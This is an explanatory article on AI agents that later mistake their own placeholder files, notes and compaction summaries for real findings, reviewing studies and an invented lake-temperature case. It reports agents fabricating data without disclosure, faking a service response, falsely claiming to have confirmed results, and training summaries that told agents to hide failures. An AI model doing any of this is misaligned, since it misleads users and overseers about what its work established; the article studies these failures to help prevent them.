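# AI agents that mistake their own traces for discoveries

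## What does it mean for an agent to mistake its own trace for a discovery?

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal by taking actions through tools, such as running commands or editing files. Agents now work on programming and research tasks for hours at a time, during which they write files and test data, edit code, keep notes, and leave records on outside services. Anything an agent leaves behind is a trace. The agent may later come across one of its traces, have no record of having made it, and report it as a fact about the world. That report is a false discovery, a finding that exists only because the investigator produced it.

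### An invented case

Suppose a user asks an agent how the summer water temperature of a certain lake has changed since 1990. The measurements are on a public server that isn't responding. To keep working on the plotting code, the agent writes a short script that fills a file, lake_temps.csv, with placeholder numbers for 35 summers. The values start at 14 °C, rise by 0.03 °C per year, and include random noise of about 0.4 °C so that the test plot looks realistic. The agent describes the file as temporary in its working text.

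The agent then works on other parts of the job, and the task history grows long. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, so the software around it replaces the older history with a summary. The summary includes the line "lake data in lake_temps.csv, plotting code works" but nothing about the failed download. The agent opens the file, fits a straight line, and reports that the lake has warmed by 0.3 °C per decade.

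The fit is correct. With that many summers and that little noise, the slope should be about four and a half standard errors from zero, so it would easily pass an ordinary significance test. But the warming is just the 0.03 that the agent typed into its script.

The software around the model is the harness. It runs the model's tool calls and decides what text the model sees. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from the company that makes the Claude models, treats an evaluation of "an agent" as an evaluation of harness and model together, and the lake case shows why: the model wrote the placeholder numbers, but the harness dropped the record of them. The workspace is everything the agent can change and later read, including files, databases, running services and memory notes. (Memory notes are text that the agent saves outside the context window so that it can pick up its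 progress later, sometimes in another session.)

A run is one attempt by an agent at one task, from start to stop. The Anthropic guide calls this a "trial" and distinguishes its transcript, the complete record of outputs and tool calls, from its outcome, the final state of the environment. In the lake case, a full transcript would still include the failed download and the script, even though that part is no longer in the model's context.

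Compaction replaces the older history with something shorter. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) describes it as the agent summarising its state or selecting a part of it, after which the model receives only the shortened version. Anthropic's developer documentation also describes a milder method, tool-result clearing, which drops old outputs but keeps the record that each call took place. That might have prevented the mistake in the lake case, since the model would still have seen the call that wrote the file.

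Here, "reset" means returning an environment to a known state before the next run, which would remove lake_temps.csv. Anthropic uses "context reset" for something close to the opposite in an account of its harness for long coding tasks. The harness clears the context window, which removes the agent's memory of its traces, and starts a fresh agent with a handoff document. The files stay where they were, including any traces the earlier agent left.

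### Five steps

For an agent to make this mistake, five things have to happen:

1. The agent leaves a trace.
2. The record of the trace's origin drops out of the text the agent works from.
3. The agent meets the trace again.
4. It takes the trace for something it found.
5. No check catches the error before it reaches the report.

If any one of these conditions fails, the agent makes no false discovery, though the trace may remain in the workspace, where the next agent could find it.

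Researchers have documented the first step well. For *SciIntegrity-Bench*, Yang, Liu and Xu (2026) built 33 research tasks that no one could complete honestly and gave them to seven models. Some tasks lacked the data they called for; in one, the file contained nine column headings and no rows. All seven models generated synthetic data in the missing-data tasks instead of stopping, and they differed only in whether they disclosed it. When Yang and colleagues removed the pressure to finish from the prompt, undisclosed fabrication fell from 20.6% to 3.2%, but the models made up data as often as before.

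Disclosure is less helpful for later steps than one would hope. An agent that tells its user "I used synthetic values" has still left a file of those values in the workspace. If the warning is only in the conversation, compaction can remove it while the file remains.

The same thing happens in tasks that weren't designed to trap agents. In *PRBench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents reproduce physics papers, some agents wrote plausible simulation code, ran into errors or slow convergence, and then produced output files that met the format requirements but contained fabricated data. In *From FAIR to AWARE*, Kuznetsov, Pantiukhin and colleagues (2026) catalogue 28 incidents from four agent systems that their group built for Earth science. In one incident, which closely resembles the lake example, agents responded to a failed download by filling variables named like climate-model output with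 random numbers.

Still, all of this is evidence only about step one. A model that fills an empty table and reports the result in the same session has fabricated data, but it hasn't rediscovered anything. We can't infer how often the whole chain occurs from how often its first step does, and Kuznetsov and colleagues warn against inferring any rates from their counts.

Compaction is the obvious way for the second step to happen. *Wait...what was I doing?* (2026) describes the problem that follows, in which the agent has to work out from what remains which of its claims it had established. But a record of origin can also be lost without compaction, and one incident in the Earth-science catalogue went through nearly every step of the chain that way. A tool stored earlier downloads by variable, years and region, but not by month. It saved a file of observations for June to August. When a later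 request asked for all twelve months, the tool returned the same file as a successful match, and the incomplete record became the observational baseline for a comparison of several climate models. The measurements in the file were real, but the system had introduced the gap in them. The message the agent read did not show the months, so reading it more carefully would not have helped. A developer eventually noticed the pattern.

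An agent can easily come across its trace again, because agents search and reread their workspaces as part of ordinary work. Once the trace is in material that the agent treats as evidence, self-contamination has occurred. The fourth step is source confusion, in which the agent reads the content accurately but is wrong about where it came from. Data files make this mistake easy. Kuznetsov and colleagues point out that a free-running climate projection, a satellite retrieval and a blend of model and observations all load as identical-looking arrays, with nothing in the files to mark the difference. A table of placeholder temperatures would load the same way. Some traces also carry a false label. Early versions of the group's systems published synthetic stand-in climatologies at high confidence and cited real datasets as their source.

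A natural check is to trace each reported number back to a file, but this can miss the error. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, wrote a program to do this for papers by AI research agents. It looks for the number in the agent's result files and tests whether the surrounding words point to the right source. Human annotators agreed with 78 of the 85 numbers it certified. Yet the lake trend would probably pass, because 0.3 °C per decade does follow from lake_temps.csv. Alfaqeeh and colleagues say that certification shows support in the recorded artifacts but does not make the experiment sound. A check for self-contamination must also establish the file's provenance, including who or what made it, when, and from which inputs.

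Kuznetsov and colleagues use a code checker that now halts any analysis that fills data variables from a random-number generator, and it has already done so in practice. They also banned synthetic fallbacks, so a tool that cannot reach its real source must return an explicit failure that names what is missing.

### Where the trace sits, and who made it

Cases differ in what carries the trace. The examples below are all invented.

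| Carrier | What the agent left | What it later reports |
|---|---|---|
| File | Placeholder temperatures | The lake is warming |
| Code change | A 30-second limit, set while debugging | The designers chose a 30-second limit |
| Memory note | A guess that a data supplier rounds its figures | The supplier is known to round its figures |
| Summary | An inference that a fault lies in the network | Earlier tests traced the fault to the network |
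| Outside service | A test complaint in a public bug tracker | Users are complaining about the bug |

Summarising an agent's history can erase the record of where an entry came from, and it can also create a trace that the agent later mistakes for a discovery. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) describes agents that cannot tell, after compaction, which entries the environment established and which the summarising model inferred. Traces on outside services are harder to clean up, because deleting the agent's workspace does not remove a test complaint it filed elsewhere, and other people may read the complaint.

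Which run made the trace also matters, mostly because it determines where a record of the trace's origin might survive. If the same run made it, as in the lake example, the record is in that run's own transcript. If an earlier run made it and nobody reset the environment, the record is in a different transcript, which may no longer exist, and the leftover file looks like part of the new run's task.

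The trace can also come from another agent. Anthropic's coding harness had a planner, a generator and an evaluator that communicated by writing files for one another to read. In a team like that, the reader never had the record of a file's origin in its context, so the second step requires no forgetting. Another agent's file is arguably not the agent's "own" trace, but this makes no difference to a user who gets a single report from the whole team, because the system still created the data it reports as a discovery.

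### Errors that look similar

People who evaluate AI models already use "contamination" for a different problem, in which answers to benchmark questions leak into a model's training data. Those answers come from other people and reach the model before the run begins. Self-contamination happens in the workspace, during or between runs, and can occur even when the question is new and has no published answer.

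Deliberate cheating is harder to separate from this kind of mistake. In one SciIntegrity-Bench task, a model that had no key for an outside service wrote a fake response from that service, complete with a message ID and usage statistics, and delivered its analysis as if the call had succeeded. The model had only just written the response, so it wasn't mistaken about the origin. But if a second agent, or the same one after compaction, found the fake response in a folder and analysed it in good faith, its report would be an honest error based on a deceptive file. A practical test is whether the agent's context window showed where the response came from when the agent wrote its report. With a sufficiently complete log, this can be checked without settling what the model intended.

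An agent can also invent a claim with no trace behind it. One of the Earth-science systems stated that an inland city was about 392 kilometres from the nearest coast, although the data it had received contained no such distance. The number came from the model's training. A search of the workspace for it finds nothing, which is at least a warning, whereas a search for the lake's warming leads to a neat table of temperatures.

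In the benchmark they studied, Alfaqeeh and colleagues hand-labelled 256 numerical claims from 18 agent-written papers. About four in five of the unsupported claims matched a value in the agent's own files that belonged to a different experiment, metric or run. A simple test for whether a number appears anywhere in the files would have accepted 87–95% of these. They include genuine results that an agent attached to the wrong experiment as well as cases of self-contamination, so four in five is not a rate of false discoveries in the sense used here.

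### A precedent from virology

Researchers made this mistake long before there were AI agents. *Detection of an infectious retrovirus, XMRV, in blood cells of patients* (Lombardi et al., 2009) reported the virus's DNA in 68 of 101 people with chronic fatigue syndrome and 8 of 218 healthy people. *Origin of XMRV and its Demise as a Human Pathogen* (Hohn and Bannert, 2011) recounts that some patients began taking antiretroviral drugs.

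Paprotka and colleagues (2011), in *Recombinant origin of the retrovirus XMRV*, then traced the virus to a human prostate tumour that researchers had kept growing in mice. Early passages of the tumour lacked XMRV and later ones had it. Two viral sequences in the mice's DNA had recombined to form XMRV. The chance of the same recombination happening twice was about one in a trillion, so Paprotka and colleagues concluded that laboratory virus had contaminated the human samples.

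That September the journal *Science* withdrew part of the 2009 paper, after two of its authors found laboratory-made XMRV DNA in patient samples. The journal retracted the whole paper in December. Virology Blog's *Science retracts paper on detection of XMRV in CFS patients* (2011) quotes the editor's reasons, which included failed replications and poor quality control.

### The reverse error

An investigator can also dismiss a real finding as its own doing. When the editors of *Science* first suggested a retraction in May 2011, Lombardi objected: "What if we walk away from this based on contamination and it's not contamination?" (reprinted in Retraction Watch, *Why did Science partially retract the XMRV-chronic fatigue syndrome paper?*, 2011). The result was due to contamination, but the worry was reasonable.

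An agent can also make the reverse mistake and take a real finding for its own trace. Suppose it writes placeholder data for a lake while the server is down, then later downloads the true record, which contains an abrupt jump in 2003. If its summary still mentions the placeholder data, the agent may attribute the jump to its own script and overwrite the file. Stricter checking makes this error more likely if people treat a failed check as proof that a result is false. Among the claims that the program from *Beyond fabrication* did not certify, human annotators could trace 57% in one sample and 72% in another, so discarding every uncertified number would lose more good ones than bad.

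## What does compaction do to an agent's record of what it did?

In the lake example, the summary kept the name of a data file but left out the failed download that explained the file's contents. Whether that happens depends on how the harness shortens the history, which varies a good deal between harnesses.

### How a harness shortens the history

The harness counts tokens, the word fragments that models process, and starts compaction when the count nears the limit of the context window. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, put the usual trigger at 90–95% of the window. The harness then asks a model, usually the one that has been doing the work, to summarise what has been done so far.

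In OpenCode, the open-source coding harness that Salle and colleagues used, the compaction prompt covers what the agent did, what it is working on, which files it is modifying, what comes next, which of the user's constraints should persist, and which technical decisions it made and why. It doesn't cover where a file's contents came from. A model could mention that under "what was done", but only if it judged that the origin would matter later.

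Next, the harness replaces the old history with a new context. In OpenCode, the new context contains the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the summary and an instruction to continue, so the user's original request survives only if the summary restates it. Other harnesses keep more. For example, the one in *CompactionRL* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) also keeps the agent's two most recent steps word for word.

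After compaction, the agent can no longer see anything the summary omits, including tool outputs, such as an error message from the lake server, and the reasoning the model wrote before acting. Pi, another open-source coding harness, leaves the reasoning out of what it gives the summarising model. If the agent in the lake example had called its file temporary only in its reasoning, Pi's summariser would have had to infer from the script that the file was temporary.

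Agents usually learn that compaction has taken place. Pi introduces the summary with a sentence explaining that it replaces the earlier conversation. Felix Woolford and Keisuke Suzuki report in *Wait...what was I doing?* that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, also includes a warning that the summary may be out of date, the location of the full transcript, and a request to carry on "as if the break never happened".

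A harness can also shorten the history without calling a model, using a fixed rule such as tool-result clearing. In the version Salle and colleagues tested, the harness keeps the latest tool outputs, up to 40,000 tokens, and replaces older ones with a placeholder. Some harnesses combine this pruning with retrieval by storing the full history elsewhere and giving the agent a tool to search it.

A model writing a summary has to guess what will matter before the rest of the task is known. Pruning with retrieval lets the agent decide later what it needs, but this helps only if the agent notices that something is missing. A summary can also add claims that were not in the original text, which pruning cannot do.

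### One session, restarted many times

Woolford and Suzuki compared these approaches on a real failure from coding sessions they had been generating in bulk, with one model as the developer and another as the user. In one session, the user complained that text copied from Pi with the mouse had broken lines and stray spaces, and asked for an extension to fix it. The developer agent ran on Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model small enough to run on a single graphics card.

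The agent found that Pi gives extensions access to the live object that runs its terminal display, so an extension could wrap that object's copy function and clean the text as it was copied. The agent recorded its decision to do this only in its reasoning, and compaction happened before it had written any of the extension. Afterwards, it built a workaround and wrongly told the user that there was no way to hook into the mouse copy.

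Woolford and Suzuki saved the session and its files just before compaction and restarted it from there, changing only the compaction method. They used Pi's default summary; pi-vcc, a popular extension that prunes by rule and leaves a digest of the older work; and transparent-compact-pi (TC), which Woolford designed. TC also prunes by rule, but it keeps everything the agent wrote outside its reasoning, word for word and in order. It tells the agent what kinds of content were removed and prompts it to distinguish its earlier claims from the evidence for them.

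A run counted as keeping the plan if its finished code hooked into Pi's own mouse copy.

| Method | What the agent sees of its earlier work | What it can look up | Runs that kept the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| No compaction | Everything | No need | 15 of 15 |
| TC | Its own prose, one line per tool call, a note on what is missing | The full record, including reasoning | 24 of 35 |
| Pi's default | A model-written summary | Nothing | 13 of 35 |
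| pi-vcc | A digest, plus the most recent stretch | Earlier entries, without reasoning | 12 of 35 |

The pair registered their hypotheses in advance, and the scorers, three separate instances of Claude Opus, didn't know which method had produced which code. These precautions matter because Woolford built the winning method, TC. The scorers agreed on every run. If TC were no better than the others, gaps this large would occur less than 1% of the time.

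The reason TC did better is less certain. When Woolford and Suzuki removed TC's explanatory notes, 20 of 35 runs kept the plan, a drop that could be due to chance. When they instead blocked TC's search tool from reaching the agent's reasoning, 40 of 70 runs kept it, still well ahead of the other two methods. They think that a decision affects what the agent writes and does next, and that an agent can recover the decision from that record. For example, TC preserved a sentence the agent wrote just after it had the idea, saying it would check how extensions connect to the terminal object.

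The notes did change what agents looked for. With the notes, agents searched the old history 37 times. Eight of those searches were for the design or earlier decisions, and six brought back the original plan. In five of those six runs, the agent adopted the plan at once and kept it. Agents without the notes also made 37 searches, but they looked for old commands, outputs and findings, never for the design.

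Rereading the code did not reliably bring agents back to the plan. Across all the compaction methods tested on Qwen, agents that had already mentioned the plan when they reread the relevant file kept it in 65 of 76 runs. Agents that read the same file without having mentioned the plan kept it in only 38 of 86. Some read a line as a setting fixed after start-up, while others read the same line as a function they could replace. This comparison is exploratory, and agents that mentioned the plan may have differed in other ways. Still, it's a reason not to assume that an agent can correct a bad summary by looking at the workspace again.

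### A conclusion the agent never reached

In 26 of the 35 default Pi summaries, the summarising model wrote, without qualification, that an extension could not reach or change the mouse copy. The agent had worked out the opposite before compaction, but in reasoning that was not included in the summariser's input.

Of the 35 agents, 31 mentioned compaction or referred to the summary as something reported to them, so most knew they were working from a second-hand account. Twelve agents doubted one of the summary's claims and checked it, nearly always a claim about trailing spaces, which a quick test could settle. But agents accepted the claim that the copy was out of reach, and a few presented it as their own result. One wrote "I confirmed earlier there's no public API" for intercepting the copy, though it had not confirmed this.

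The record shows source confusion. The model wrote a sentence while summarising and later mistook that trace for the result of an investigation. Recognising its own writing wouldn't have helped the agent much, because the same model had written the summary.

It's harder to show that the false sentence changed what the agents built. Woolford and Suzuki found no clear link in the default-summary runs between the claim in the summary and whether the agent kept the plan, and several agents overturned a strongly negative summary quite quickly. Agents also arrived at the same false belief without a summary that suggested it. Among runs that dropped the plan, this belief was the main reason in 14 of 22 with the default summary, 13 of 23 under pi-vcc and 8 of 11 under TC. So losing the record may have done more damage than adding the false claim.

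The reverse error also occurred. One agent using pi-vcc searched its history, got an incomplete result, and concluded that something it had verified had "never actually been verified".

These results all come from one decision in one session, which Woolford and Suzuki chose because compaction had gone wrong there. They had found only a handful of similar cases, none as clear. The figure of 26 of 35 is therefore a rate for repeated summaries of a single history. A larger model might have written better summaries.

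They ran a partial check on GPT-6.1 Terra, a hosted OpenAI model, which continued the same session. It kept the plan in 14 of 20 runs with TC (without access to reasoning) and in none of 20 with Pi's default summary, so the advantage of TC is unlikely to be limited to one small model. Sixteen of the 20 default summaries concluded that there was no supported way to intercept the copy, but the four runs whose summaries didn't draw that conclusion also lost the plan. Because Terra's reasoning is hidden, nobody can tell whether it took the summary's conclusion for its own work.

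*When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (Chu, 2026) also found additions in summaries, though it looked only for claims about what an agent may or must do. In about 2,100 summaries of synthetic tasks by two small open models, AI readers confirmed restrictions with no basis in the record in 1.2% of one model's summaries and 2.4% of the other's, and baseless permissions in 0.1% and 1.3%, respectively. In one example, an approver had withdrawn an approval, but the summary still listed it as given. The true rates on these tasks could be higher, because the readers saw only summaries that a simple filter had flagged, and the filter may have missed some cases.

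### The cost across many tasks

*CompAct-Bench* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of compaction on 200 tasks: 79 web-research questions, 96 software repairs and 25 jobs in a company workspace. An agent with its full history had solved each task in all three attempts. The researchers cut one successful run of each task a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through, and had a model compress the history to a tenth of its length. The original agent then continued from the compressed version, with the environment as it had been at the cut. The agent stayed the same throughout, so differences in the results reflect the model that did the compressing.

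Averaged over 12 compressing models, 56.7% of the continuations succeeded. The best, Claude Opus 5, reached 68.5%, and the worst 46.0%.

That probably overstates the harm compaction does in everyday use. The coding histories were short, so a tenth of one was only a few hundred tokens. Continuations could also take only as many further actions as the original run had needed, so an agent that required one extra step to recheck something failed, however good its compressed history was. More than nine in ten failures were agents running out of actions this way.

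Chen and colleagues then had GPT-5.6-Sol list the information an agent would need at each cut and compare it with the compressed version. The model classified 69.1% of these items as preserved, 25.3% as missing and 5.6% as distorted. The researchers checked a subset by hand. The table gives the share of failed continuations whose compressed history contained each type of error. A run "stopped early" if it failed with actions left, for example by submitting a wrong answer.

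| Error in the compressed history | Stopped early | Ran out of actions |
|---|---|---|
| An important fact is missing | 47.8% | 48.8% |
| A claim contradicts the evidence | 40.3% | 35.2% |
| An open guess appears as a conclusion | 56.7% | 46.0% |
| A settled question is missing or open again | 0.0% | 3.6% |
| Finished or pending work is wrong or missing | 55.2% | 44.6% |
| A goal or rule has changed or gone missing | 25.4% | 24.3% |

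Missing facts mostly waste time. Failed runs with this error repeated finished work more often than other failed runs did, by 18 percentage points. The more worrying error for false discoveries is a guess that turns into a conclusion, which was more common among the runs that stopped early. But early stops were rare, so their percentages rest on few cases. The figures also cover only failed runs, so they can't show that an error caused the failure.

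One case study closely resembles the chain in the lake example. The agent had to name a girls' school that had merged with a boys' school in the 1990s. The merged school had a Latin name and stood in a town dating back to the second half of the 19th century. In its second round of searching, the agent added "gold rush town" to a query. There was no gold rush in the question, but the agent repeated the phrase in most of its later queries, and all 12 compressing models passed it on as if it were part of the question.

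From then on, models treated the phrase as evidence. Just before compaction, the agent had found Emmanuel College in Warrnambool, Australia, which fits the merger clue but has a Hebrew name. Doubao Seed 2.1 Pro, one of the compressing models, described Warrnambool as a port of the 1850s gold rush and wrote that all the main points matched. GPT-5.6-Sol counted it against the same school that Warrnambool isn't mainly known for gold. Several agents then submitted a college in Charters Towers, which did have a gold rush, even though the college was formed from three schools. About five in six continuations ended early with a wrong answer. The correct answer was a convent school in Springs, a South African mining town.

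The gold rush idea came from the agent's own query, not from compaction. The original agent, with its full history, also went on searching goldfield towns before it found the answer. But in the full history the phrase appears inside the agent's query, so its source is clear. In the compressed versions it looks like a condition set by the user. The agents could still have compared those versions with the original question, which was also in context.

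In another of Chen and colleagues' cases, compaction kept a fact but often lost the conclusion the agent had drawn from it. An agent looking for a medical article with seven authors had found one that matched a rare clue, but ruled it out because it had eight authors. All 12 compressed histories recorded the eight authors, yet in eight of them the article was a candidate again. Five of the agents that received these eight histories used up all 39 remaining actions without an answer. The agents that received the other four all succeeded, two of them within six actions. All 12 histories would have scored about the same on a test that only counted surviving facts.

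### Files as memory

The traces agents leave behind can also make up for lost history. In the coding tasks, Chen and colleagues gave some agents the partly finished repository with no history and no summary. When the cut came a quarter of the way through, these agents solved 66.7% of the tasks, compared with 48.5% for agents that started from the untouched repository with the same number of actions. The figures were 58.1% and 35.5% at the halfway point, and 71.9% and 15.6% at three quarters.

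Adding a compressed history to the half-finished repository did not improve the success rate at the earliest cut, but raised it to 72.7% at the second and 86.1% at the third. In web research, which leaves no files behind, agents solved 7.4% of tasks at the latest cut without any history and 34.6% with the compressed history.

An agent that receives only the repository has no record that it made the edits in it. It treats them as part of the code it was given and builds on them. The agent in the lake example did the same with its data file. Building on the edits helps in this experiment because every repository came from a run that went on to succeed, so the edits were generally sound. Chen and colleagues didn't test what happens when the saved work is wrong.

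Salle and colleagues also found that files protect agents from much of the damage compaction does. They tested agents on long tasks: reproducing machine-learning papers, rebuilding programs from scratch and training small language models. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which both have context windows of about a million tokens, scored about the same whether compaction began at 160,000 tokens or at 380,000. GPT-5.4 went through roughly 15 compactions per run at the lower threshold and two at the higher. But the older GPT-5.3-Codex has a smaller window, and its score on the paper-reproduction tasks fell from about 0.60 to 0.38 at the lowest threshold.

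No method reliably beat the ordinary summary, even one that saved the full history to a file and gave the agent its location. Salle and colleagues attribute the small effects to the benchmarks, where the goal never changes and the agent's progress is on disk, so the agent can reread most of what it has lost. They used only a few tasks from each benchmark, with two runs per task and setting, so they could easily have missed moderate effects.

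The scores may also not reflect this problem, because the graders in the paper-reproduction tasks assessed the code without running it to see whether it reproduced the results. An agent that mistook placeholder results for real ones would have lost few points, if any.

Summaries preserved rules less reliably than scores. The program-rebuilding tasks came with three rules against cheating: don't copy the original program, don't use the internet, and write an original implementation. On average, about one of the three was missing from the first summary and about two from the tenth, although the summarising prompt called for constraints that should persist. Each summary builds on the previous one, so a rule omitted once is unlikely to return. Models varied widely, with Claude Opus 4.6 omitting an average of 0.5 rules per summary and GPT-5.3-Codex omitting 2.7. The missing rules don't explain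 the cheating that occurred, because it began before the first compaction.

The same pattern appeared in 44 real coding sessions between people and agents. Summaries omitted 6% of the users' requirements for what to build, but 36% of their instructions about how to work. Salle and colleagues suggest that models keep what they need to continue the task, and are more likely to drop rules because they can continue without them, though perhaps incorrectly.

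A note that a file holds placeholder data is information of the second kind, and the agent can plot the numbers without it. The agent can't recover the note by opening the file, as it can with the state of the code, unless it wrote the note there. None of these studies measured how often summaries drop notes about origin, but the figures for rules give some reason to expect that it happens often.

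### Training better summaries

The quality of a summary affects the work that follows. Li and colleagues kept the same working agent, GLM-4.7-Flash, and changed only the model that wrote its summaries. On 200 software repair tasks, the success rate ranged from 49.0% with the weakest summariser to 55.5% with the strongest.

They then trained models to write better summaries through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that led to success. Each attempt received a single reward, based on whether the agent solved the task. This reward applied to the summaries as well as the work, with no separate score for summary quality.

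The larger of their two models, GLM-4.5-Air, solved 59.8% of the repairs before this training and 66.4% after it. Most of that gain came from practising with compaction switched on. When Li and colleagues left the summaries themselves out of the training, the model still solved 64.5%, and the difference of about two points is within the variation between their test runs. The difference was clearer on a set of command-line tasks, where the model scored 26.2% when trained on the summaries and 21.7% when not. Training on the summaries also made them longer and more detailed, while the summaries became shorter without it.

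A more detailed summary is more likely to keep a note about where a file came from. But the reward depends only on what the task's tests can detect. If the tests don't check whether the data are real, a summary that omits the word "placeholder" gets the same reward as one that includes it.

Training can also make summaries worse. Chu cites an OpenAI report that some summaries from its own reinforcement learning contained instructions to hide failures and to invent missing data without disclosing it. An agent that followed the second kind of instruction after compaction would be making up data because of a note it had written to itself. OpenAI flagged 2.15% of summaries for one model and 0.27% for another, including summaries with either kind of instruction, and reported that better grading for alignment lowered the rate in later training runs.

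## Can a language model tell what it made from what it found?

If an agent has lost the record of where a trace came from, it has to judge the origin from the remaining evidence. People often have to do the same with their own memories, and psychologists have studied how they do it.

Marcia Johnson, Shahin Hashtroudi and Stephen Lindsay set out the standard account in *Source Monitoring* (1993), which is that people infer a memory's source from its qualities. *The AI Memory Gap* (2025), a study of how well people remember what they created with and without AI, lists the main ones: perceptual detail, a sense of time and place, emotion, and signs of the thinking that produced the content. A memory of a conversation usually includes a voice and a room, while a memory of an idea that someone worked out alone includes some of the thinking that led to it.

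These inferences can go wrong in either direction. In cryptomnesia, someone recalls an old idea and mistakes it for a new one of their own. Similarly, people who program for their own purposes often credit themselves with code snippets they copied. The agent in the lake example made the opposite mistake: it took something it had made for something it had found. Psychologists call the ability to tell what one made from what one found reality monitoring.

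A language model receives one long sequence of text, in which the harness labels each message with a role, such as user, model or tool. Besides these labels, the model can use position and style as cues to where text came from. For example, if a command that writes a file comes before the file's contents, the model can connect the two. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) measured how models internally represent who is speaking, and reports that models tend to go by style when it conflicts with the label.

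### Words the model made up

In *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026) gave six open-weight models (four versions of Gemma 3, plus Llama 3.3 and Llama 4) a test that psychologists use on people. In half the trials, the model received two words and had to copy the second. In the other half, it received one word and had to make up a second to go with it. It then had to say whether it had been given the second word or made it up.

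In the first experiment, this question came in the same message as the word task or a few messages later. All six models identified 100% of their own words. This took little memory, because the original task was still in the context window and a word missing from a pair there meant that the model had supplied it. Some models were also too ready to claim words as their own. When the question came in a later message, one 12-billion-parameter Gemma model was right about only 48% of the words it had supplied and 54% of those it had copied correctly.

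In the second experiment, the model worked through 10 or 20 word pairs before being asked about their sources. Its average accuracy was 47.6% on its own words and 66.4% on supplied words, where guessing would give 50%. In half the conversations, the model received feedback on its answers. Without feedback, it scored 38.5% on its own words and 76.3% on supplied words.

The 76.3% score mostly reflects a tendency to answer "external". The models gave that answer for 76% of the supplied words and also for 62% of the words they had made up. One Gemma model got all of its own words wrong in 376 of 400 conversations. Only Llama 3.3 could clearly tell the two kinds apart. Feedback made the models answer "external" less often, but on average it didn't make them much better at separating the two. Their stated confidence was almost unrelated to whether they were right. People doing similar tasks also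 tend to answer "external", but they score well above chance.

It's not obvious why the models did so badly, since the questions came in the same conversation as the words. They may have failed to look back, and some of the early messages may also have been out of view. Ranjan and colleagues left the context length at the default of the software that ran the models, and such software can drop old messages when a conversation outgrows the limit. So the experiment doesn't show whether the early messages were just far back or were missing. Today's strongest models would probably be much better at searching 40 short messages, but that doesn't help once compaction has removed the messages.

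### Kinder ratings for its own work

Having written something can affect how a model judges it, even when nobody asks who wrote it. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had models write code patches for real software problems and rate how likely each patch was to be correct. Sometimes the model rated a patch in the same response or in its next turn. In the baseline, it saw the identical patch in a user's message at the start of a new conversation.

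Models gave the same patch a higher rating when it appeared as their own turn, and the increase was larger for patches that didn't work. At baseline, a working patch had a 99% chance of getting a higher rating than a broken one. That chance fell to 92% when the model rated its own previous turn and to 89% when it wrote and rated the patch in one response. The bias appeared to some degree in all ten models tested, though not in every task. In a simulation with confidential emails, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a leak at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but at 0 when the leak was its own action.

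Telling a model "you wrote this" had little effect, typically less than half a point on the ten-point scale. In the coding tests, the bias shrank or vanished when Khullar and colleagues put another model's patch in the model's own turn. So the role label doesn't seem to be enough, and the text may also need to resemble what the model would have written.

This suggests that an agent judges a placeholder file differently over the course of a run. While the agent can still see that it wrote the file, it may overrate the quality of the contents. After compaction, it reads the file through a tool, outside its own turn, and may well be more critical, but it has lost the information that would lead it to check whether the numbers are real. Using a fresh conversation or a second model would avoid the generous ratings but wouldn't help identify where the file came from. Khullar and colleagues didn't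 test long agent runs or compaction, so this is only an extrapolation.

### When the earlier answer is wrong

A model's earlier statement can compete with evidence it sees later. Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026), in *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, first asked four open-weight models difficult research questions without any sources and kept the wrong answers. They then asked each question again with passages that included the right answer. In some conversations, the model's own wrong answer appeared as an earlier reply ("The answer is ..."). In others, a user said they were certain of the same wrong answer and asked the model to confirm it.

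The table shows how much accuracy changed, in percentage points, compared with giving the model the same passages and no wrong answer.

| Model | Model's own earlier reply | User insists |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron | −16.1 | −32.9 |
| gpt-oss | −2.0 | −12.6 |
| Gemma | −1.1 | −2.4 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.0 | −3.5 |

Three of the four models nearly always recovered from their own mistake when the right answer was available, but Nemotron's accuracy fell from 73% to 57%. A user insisting on the wrong answer reduced accuracy more, although gpt-oss declined to answer more often than it gave in. The two conditions differ in both speaker and wording, so comparing them can't show that models give more weight to users' claims than to their own.

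The earlier answer had much more influence when the passages were on topic but didn't contain the right answer. With no earlier reply in the conversation, Gemma sensibly declined to answer 383 of these questions. When the conversation included its earlier wrong answer, stated confidently, Gemma repeated that answer for 160 of them.

The phrasing of the earlier answer also mattered. Among responses that committed to an answer, 59% repeated the earlier one when it was labeled "My best guess", and 82% did when it was stated as plain fact. Compaction can remove this kind of hedge, as it did in the CompAct-Bench histories where guesses turned into conclusions.

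When an agent opens its own placeholder data, its situation is closer to Gemma's than to one where the passages settle the question. The file may be the only evidence the agent has, in which case nothing contradicts it.

The model may not have to regard the earlier text as its own for this to happen. In *Position Matters More Than Channel* (2026), a model corrected 80.2% of its errors when given a short note with the right answer, but only 23.3% when its own mistaken reasoning was replayed before the note. Part of this gap arises because the replay also makes the model less likely to change its answer without a note, but a 40-point drop remains after accounting for that. Adding an argument to the note brought corrections back up to 71.4%.

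Replaying a correct answer also protected it against bad advice. The experimenters detected no difference in this effect between presenting the text as the model's own and presenting it as a quotation, though their data can't rule out a difference of about five points. If the same is true of wrong answers, an agent could stick to a false statement just as firmly after forgetting that it wrote it.

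Two other studies found a similar effect. *Contextual Drag* (2026) reports that wrong drafts in the context bias later reasoning towards similar errors. In *The Cost of Conversation* (2026), planting wrong earlier replies reduced the accuracy of all six video models tested by 2.2 to 28.9 points. Keeping earlier replies in the conversation also made final answers depend less on the video.

### Messages the user never sent

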